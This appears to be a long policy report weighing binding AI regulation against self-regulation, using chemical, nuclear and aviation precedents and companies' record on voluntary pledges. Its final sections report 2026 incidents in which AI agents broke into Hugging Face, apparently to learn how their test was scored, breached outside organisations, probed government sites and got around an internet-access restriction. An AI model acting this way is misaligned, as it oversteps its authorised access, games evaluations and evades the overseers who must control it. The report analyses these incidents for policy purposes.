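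Several prominent people have concluded that governments should wait. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once people understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2024, seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

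Casper and colleagues collect these statements and reply that choosing to wait also affects what evidence appears. Companies publish selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about its work. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not a decisive one, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025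 they found that the United States had fully put in place only one, a government AI institute.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants no law until the science is settled, but it offers little support for strict capability limits. The two camps may disagree less than the argument over "evidence" suggests. The seventeen researchers also favoured a registry and incident reporting, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't refute the argument.

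The evidence has since changed, though not enough to convince a determined sceptic. AI models escaped their developers' control in several incidents during 2026, but the law firm Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents companies had disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A legislature that requires a catastrophe as proof of the risk cannot act until after one has happened.

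### Who pays for the rules, and who gains from them

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose that tests and paperwork cost any developer $5 million a year. That is 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 25% of a $20 million one. The usual remedy is to regulate only the largest developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a high threshold for training computation automatically exempts smaller companies because they can't afford to reach it. But the exemption shrinks as computation gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years.

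The cost argument is much stronger against rules on how people use AI than against rules for frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for many "consequential" decisions made with AI. An employer might have needed one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A law for five or ten frontier developers places no such burden on ordinary businesses, and those developers have already promised to do much of what process rules would require.

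Exemptions for small companies don't solve a problem faced by developers of open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't watch how people use their copies or take them back, so a duty to monitor or withdraw the model would amount to a ban on publishing it. Thomas would shift the duty, at least for foreign open models, to American businesses that offer them to customers. These businesses could use only cleared versions listed on a public register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Open models would remain available, but with a delay, and their users would bear some of the cost.

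Large companies may even welcome expensive rules, because they already employ safety staff and lawyers and can absorb requirements that keep start-ups out. Regulatory capture is economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it supervises. The knowledge gap can also lead to capture, because officials who depend on companies for their facts, and may hope to work for them later, can come to share the companies' view of what counts as a risk. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this complaint about Google, arguing that the company helps define what counts as an AI problem when it proposes a regulator.

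Regulatory capture, a common argument against creating a regulator, counts against binding rules only if a captured regulator would be worse than none, because companies already write their own rules under self-regulation. A captured regulator could be worse if it shut out competitors or persuaded the public that someone was keeping watch when nobody was.

### Designs that share the work

The management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour also addresses the knowledge gap. Companies choose their own measures, so the regulator only has to judge whether they are managing their risks seriously, which takes less knowledge than prescribing the tests. One of their examples of AI going wrong shows how such regulation could fail. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but failed to identify what she was. The person meant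 to take over was allegedly watching television. A company can likewise appoint a risk manager who doesn't do the job, and a regulator who reads only the company's plan won't notice.

*From Principles to Rules* treats flexibility as something policymakers can adjust for each safety practice. It examines nine practices, such as testing models and securing their weights, and considers how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it. A law might first require companies to protect their weights from theft, and a regulator could add particular controls as experience showed which ones worked. This suits a field where people are still learning, but companies can interpret the principle themselves until someone adds the detail.

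Ball and Ramakrishnan would change the test for whether the law covers a company. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A rule about individual models would miss the theft of a valuable algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. A spending threshold could still miss a developer that found a much cheaper method, but lawmakers can follow company budgets more easily than changes in training technique.

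All three designs leave open who does the checking. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, centres on this question. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators. Each company must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which compete to find better ways of supervising and are overseen by the government. The scheme differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the outcomes. Dean Ball has proposed a similar market of licensed standards bodies, built around liability for customers' misuse of models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of his plan, the government would review the licences periodically, and Ball sees the arrangement as transitional.

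The weakness of such a market is that the company is the private regulator's customer. It wants approval at a low price, so the regulator that approves most easily may win the most business. The government could revoke that regulator's licence, but detecting the leniency would require a measure of safety that nobody has. Clark and Hadfield accept in a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that their approach won't work in all circumstances.

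The design that attracted most attention in 2026 would replace the competing regulators with a single body. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a "FINRA for AI", but Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block model releases from the start.

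In Thomas's AI version, membership would be compulsory for frontier developers. The body's staff would draft rules and test models, and the supervising agency would approve every rule. The agency could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects the industry to write only the minimum without that threat.

American law makes this arrangement awkward, because Congress can't give a private body coercive power without keeping public control over it. The Cato Institute argues in another article that close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It suggests several small evaluation bodies instead, each covering one type of risk, such as cyber or biological, under the federal agency that already deals with the subject. Experts would run the tests, but the government would decide whether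 to suspend a model, or an agency would review the decision before it took effect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, is more sceptical and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

How far any of these bodies could resist the companies depends largely on money and job security.

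| Design | Who pays the checker | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government; in the United States, the President can remove an agency's head |
| Regulatory market | The company, as a customer | The company, by changing supplier; the government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Google's proposed body | The industry funds the body, and each company hires its own auditor | Presumably the company, as the auditor's client |
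| Thomas's proposed body | Sellers of computing power, through a levy that they pass on to customers | Only the board can remove its own members |

Thomas chose the levy so that no single developer could threaten to withhold funds. His rule on dismissal addresses the risk that a president who can remove the heads of independent agencies at will could replace a strict one with a lenient one. He would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board. But each new independent member would also need the support of most of the industry's representatives, so companies could keep out a determined critic.

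### The coalition letter and Google's alternative

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about such a law on 16 September, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They also include the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index and has therefore taken a side in a dispute that its grades might help to settle.

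The signatories want the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory and enforceable standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Their reasons concern trust more than knowledge. They say that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their commitments. They add that when disclosure is voluntary, companies decide how much to reveal.

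Google's paper sets out the opposing view in detail, but it accepts more of this than one might expect. Google proposes a new body that would write binding rules, subject to a government veto, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The sharper disagreement is over audits. Until agreed benchmarks exist, auditors would check only whether a company had followed the framework it wrote. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The report would then go confidentially to the new body. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls these audits voluntary in the post introducing the paper.

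Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public report on weak security would help thieves. But a company that chooses its own auditor and is checked only against its own promises has given up little control. Google sets no date for the move to stricter audits. The companies know the most about testing, so they can influence how soon the benchmarks are ready.

The coalition's letter doesn't specify what the standards should measure or where the government would find people able to write them. An agency that copied a company's framework into law because it lacked the expertise to write something better would meet the demand for binding standards but do little to improve safety. Thomas's deadline would press slow companies to produce a rule, but it too would work only if the supervising agency could write a passable rule itself. Letting industry write the first draft therefore reduces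 the number of experts a government needs, but the government still needs enough of them to recognise a bad draft and replace it.

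## Self-regulation and binding rules in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers have written some of their own safety rules or checked their own compliance, and people arguing about frontier AI often cite these industries. The evidence is best for chemicals, because economists could compare companies that joined a self-regulatory programme with companies that stayed out.

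### Chemicals: a pledge without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members ratified in 1989. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed itself once a year and reported to the association. In the first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

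*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type, and measured how that gap changed from year to year.

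Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The difference was modest, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself over time, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but too imprecise to rule out no effect. That comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members kept their old pace, possibly because the programme turned public attention towards companies outside it.

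A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a more negative conclusion about Responsible Care. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year. The study tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, using facts such as whether a firm already belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

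The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevents about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A different method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods find a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

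Self-interest probably explains why a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, also suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. But they found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other companies may have caught up. If self-interest is the explanation, AI companies' own rules should work better at preventing faults that embarrass them in front of customers than at preventing their models from helping a stranger make a pathogen.

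The association tried adding outside checks. Members began reviewing one another in 1996, with little apparent result. The programme required plants to make their safety and environmental policies public, but when campaigners telephoned plants in 1998 to ask about them, only a quarter were willing and able to answer as required. From 2005, every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors certified management practices, so a plant could presumably pass without cutting its emissions.

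### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

Defenders of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect plants against its own performance criteria. According to an account reproduced in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press them for change because they recognised that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Rees, who wrote the best-known history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

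The utilities also had a common financial interest. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO's inspectors are far more capable than the NRC's, explains that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect made the operators one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. No legislation created INPO, as Devanney stresses, but by his account a liability law gave the utilities much of their reason to create it.

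INPO could also turn to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The trade association behind Responsible Care had no comparable regulator to turn to, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose itself.

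The evidence for INPO's success is nevertheless weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Because every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members, as researchers did in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO's inspectors. Rees notes that INPO's job was also easier because there were few companies to keep in line and regulation had reduced the competition between them.

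### Aviation: a binding rule that relied on the company

Aviation had a binding rule, but the checks on compliance were weak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, but it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees, called authorized representatives, do part of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

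In preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said that Boeing had put employees under production pressure and made faulty assumptions about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The committee also accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA and found that the authorized representatives had inherent conflicts of interest. In its final report, it also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

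A strict requirement could fail here because the FAA, though it could refuse a certificate, depended on Boeing for the facts that would have justified a refusal. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some instances in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. The committee also called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld certain safety information from the FAA and its customers, although no rule required the company to share it.

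This is one major failure, as described by the staff of the committee's majority party, and it doesn't show how often delegated checking goes wrong. Regulators have certified many safe aircraft with manufacturers' help. Their reason for delegating, which AI companies also give, is that the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The case supports a narrow lesson, that a law relying on companies' own tests needs officials who can question the results and should require the people doing the tests to report bad news directly to those officials.

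### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers broader evidence than any of these cases. It examined which facilities followed through after committing to regulate themselves, using a sample of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so, which suggests that getting a careless company to sign a voluntary commitment may not reform it.

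Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This seems to contradict the nuclear example, but constant oversight differs from threatening a penalty to obtain a promise. A company facing such a threat may sign mainly to make it go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

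Research on other programmes has produced mixed results. Li and colleagues' review cites studies finding that 33/50, a voluntary scheme launched by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1991, reduced pollution, and others finding that it did not. Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes Program did no better than those that stayed out. Two studies did find improvement at plants certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with independent monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of certification in Responsible Care. Perhaps voluntary certification attracts companies already prepared to change, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified.

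In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more effective programmes discipline members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

### Do these conditions hold for frontier AI?

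The cases suggest four conditions for successful self-regulation: outsiders inspect companies, the threat of law is credible, one company's accident can hurt the whole industry, and outcomes are measurable. Frontier AI only partly meets each condition.

Inspections of AI companies would be harder to organise than INPO's, which could use one utility's staff to examine another's plant because the two were barely competing. An AI company is unlikely to show its training methods to a rival's engineers, so inspectors would have to come from outside the industry, where fewer people have the skills. The inspection criteria matter as much as the choice of inspectors. Google's proposed audits, which would at first check only whether a company had followed its own framework, resemble the Responsible Care certificates. INPO's inspectors used common criteria rather than each plant's own.

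AI companies do face a threat of legal action, as the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed. But the United States has no AI agency like the NRC, whose regular job is to act on inspectors' warnings. If Short and Toffel's finding about factories also applies to AI companies, promises that companies make to head off the Senate's bill on unsafe models deserve less trust than those they make under steady supervision.

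AI companies are also exposed to one another's accidents, though less than the utilities were. A disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on all of them, and frontier developers are few enough to watch one another. But they don't insure one another, and a careful company might gain customers from a careless rival's accident. The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation is a poor substitute for shared liability. King and Lenox argue that after Bhopal, chemical companies had a common interest in their public image, which a trade association can protect by working on public opinion instead of on pollution. Each company can also leave the expense of repairing the industry's reputation to others, a free-riding problem that Lenox (2004) discusses in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

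A government could create a stronger common interest by requiring frontier developers to share liability for large accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear reactor operators. Each company would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. This arrangement would be hard to extend to foreign developers, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than the whole pool could pay.

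The comparison with frontier AI is weakest on measurement. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law made every plant report its emissions, and they remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. That is true of frontier AI today, since no law requires companies to report comparable figures on how often their safeguards fail. Even self-regulation therefore needs some binding disclosure, because without it nobody can tell whether self-regulation is working. King and Lenox thought that the press or nongovernmental organisations might act as informed outsiders by publishing data on each company. The AI scorecards are roughly an attempt at this, with much poorer data.

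Timing also makes these precedents harder to apply to AI. Responsible Care and INPO both followed a serious accident, and Congress examined the certification of the 737 MAX only after two crashes. These accidents were terrible for the people they harmed, but they were limited in extent, and the industries survived to learn from them. Many advocates of frontier AI rules want to prevent a first accident that might be far larger. Inspectors' experience may also go out of date faster in AI, because a company may replace its model before an inspector finishes reporting on it. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so what an inspector learns at one plant remains useful at the next.

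## How AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies report nothing comparable to the chemical plants' emissions data, so the most thorough study of their promises relies on what the companies chose to publish. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

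### The White House commitments

The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has security practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

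A company received a 1 if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator, and a 0 if the researchers found none. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A 0 can therefore mean either that the company did nothing or that it acted without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information, so a company could keep most of the others and still score badly.

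This matters most for the protection of model weights, where the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it lists for individual companies.) Eleven companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, and some signatories hardly develop models, so they may have little to protect. But for each indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, and the others could probably have done the same without greater risk. Until they do, outsiders can't tell which of them protect their models well.

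Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies whose products didn't generate either received the maximum score. Among the eight companies whose products did, the average was 83.9%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

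Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The study measures how much companies documented. It has no comparison group or earlier baseline, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

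### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

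Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Magic and the South Korean company Naver published theirs in the summer of 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 did so around the time of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and it took six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three. These eleven companies and NVIDIA are the twelve in METR's comparison.

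Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu, but neither published a framework. In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to do so. It also urged Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish frameworks, though neither had signed the commitments.

Most of the leading American companies therefore kept their promises, some of them late. It probably helped that anyone could see whether a company had published a document by a given date. The strictness of the document was harder to judge, since each company chose its own thresholds.

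### How the promises to pause changed

A company that stops work on a model can lose its lead, so a commitment to pause is harder to keep than a promise to publish. The Future of Life Institute charges that companies have weakened their pause commitments, and the table traces the four commitments behind that charge.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety procedures fall behind the models | February 2026: no unconditional promise; some commitments depend on what competitors do |
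| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk remains Critical after safeguards | April 2025: halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; requirements may change if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
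| Meta | February 2025: stop development at the critical threshold if the company can't mitigate the risk | By mid-2026: a more detailed framework, with a pause pledge that the Future of Life Institute considers weaker |

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing its promise. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily whenever its models became too powerful for it to keep following its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot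 unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following itself. It promises to stay in line with them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, reasons that closely resemble the race argument. Gan's model gives that reasoning some support, because in it one company's restraint removes little of the danger.

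Critics reply that Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. In a LessWrong forum debate about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change "massive" and argued that if Anthropic meant its policy to depend on other companies, it could have said so from the start. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

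Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause rather than secretly breaking it. But a pause commitment is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its own because that disadvantage had become too great. The company's reasoning may be sound, but if it is, other companies' unilateral promises to pause are no more reliable than Anthropic's was.

Anthropic's new policy promises less about stopping, but it is stricter in one respect because it gives others more power to examine the company's decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic added that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

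OpenAI's changes are subtler. The first version of its framework barred further development of a model whose risk remained Critical even with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires a halt at Critical, but only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Read literally, this means OpenAI could end the halt by writing the right standards, before anyone had shown that they worked. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

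The charge is less well documented for Meta. In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Meta, to restore their pause commitments. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, but Anthropic's own text confirms the main example.

By mid-2026 several of these companies were again talking about pausing. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each call applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. None offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start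 or end a pause. A company could offer such terms sincerely or because it expected nobody to meet them.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company entered outside computer systems without permission. The best-documented case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks, included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

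The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced the following week that its models were responsible. In August OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The first of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. Anthropic may not have noticed the earlier breaches when they happened, which would be a failure of monitoring rather than honesty. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six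 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the count had reached four by the end of September, and also mentioned an incident involving Meta.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported this in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing facts that they might have tried to hide, and OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack within days of finding the cause. Neither company had promised in the White House commitments to give the public such news by a fixed deadline. SB 53 requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state of California, but the companies mostly decided when to tell the wider public, except where a victim spoke first. Breaches that neither the company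 nor the victim notices are missing from the record.

### Releases withheld and training paused

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from the same year. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for an unrestricted release because of its hacking ability. It released only a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public, though no law had required it to wait.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A refusal that costs money is better evidence of sincerity than a published policy. But the institute also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was asked about the model's possible role in a strike that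 reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If a company can't see how a customer uses its model, it has to take the customer's word that the use stays within those limits.

OpenAI has promised to halt at the Critical threshold, but in July some safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed it, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

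On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks, its first pause over safety concerns according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also began monitoring its most capable training runs more closely. The Next Web reports that this requires about 20% more computing power, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

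eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller evaluations. Other development work could continue.

At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the promise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when its critical thresholds were still hypothetical. A company has good reason to revise such rules after seeing what a dangerous model can do. But OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold while also deciding where to set it, and no outsider had to approve either decision.

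A second pause followed in September. On the 20th an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the incidents involving government websites. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests.

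Shelving a flagship model a few weeks before its release is costly, and a purely cynical company would be unlikely to do it. The decision therefore counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition always overrides caution. It fits Gan's model less well than Fudenberg and Koh's, in which danger can slow a leader. But OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had got out of control, so they are stronger evidence that the company responds to visible trouble than that it prevents trouble.

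The companies also faced some government constraints. Under SB 53, California could arguably have sued OpenAI if the company had ignored its published promise to halt. The federal government had shown with its order against Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market. In June the president set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. In August the White House went over the framework for these evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that this arrangement is voluntary in name only.

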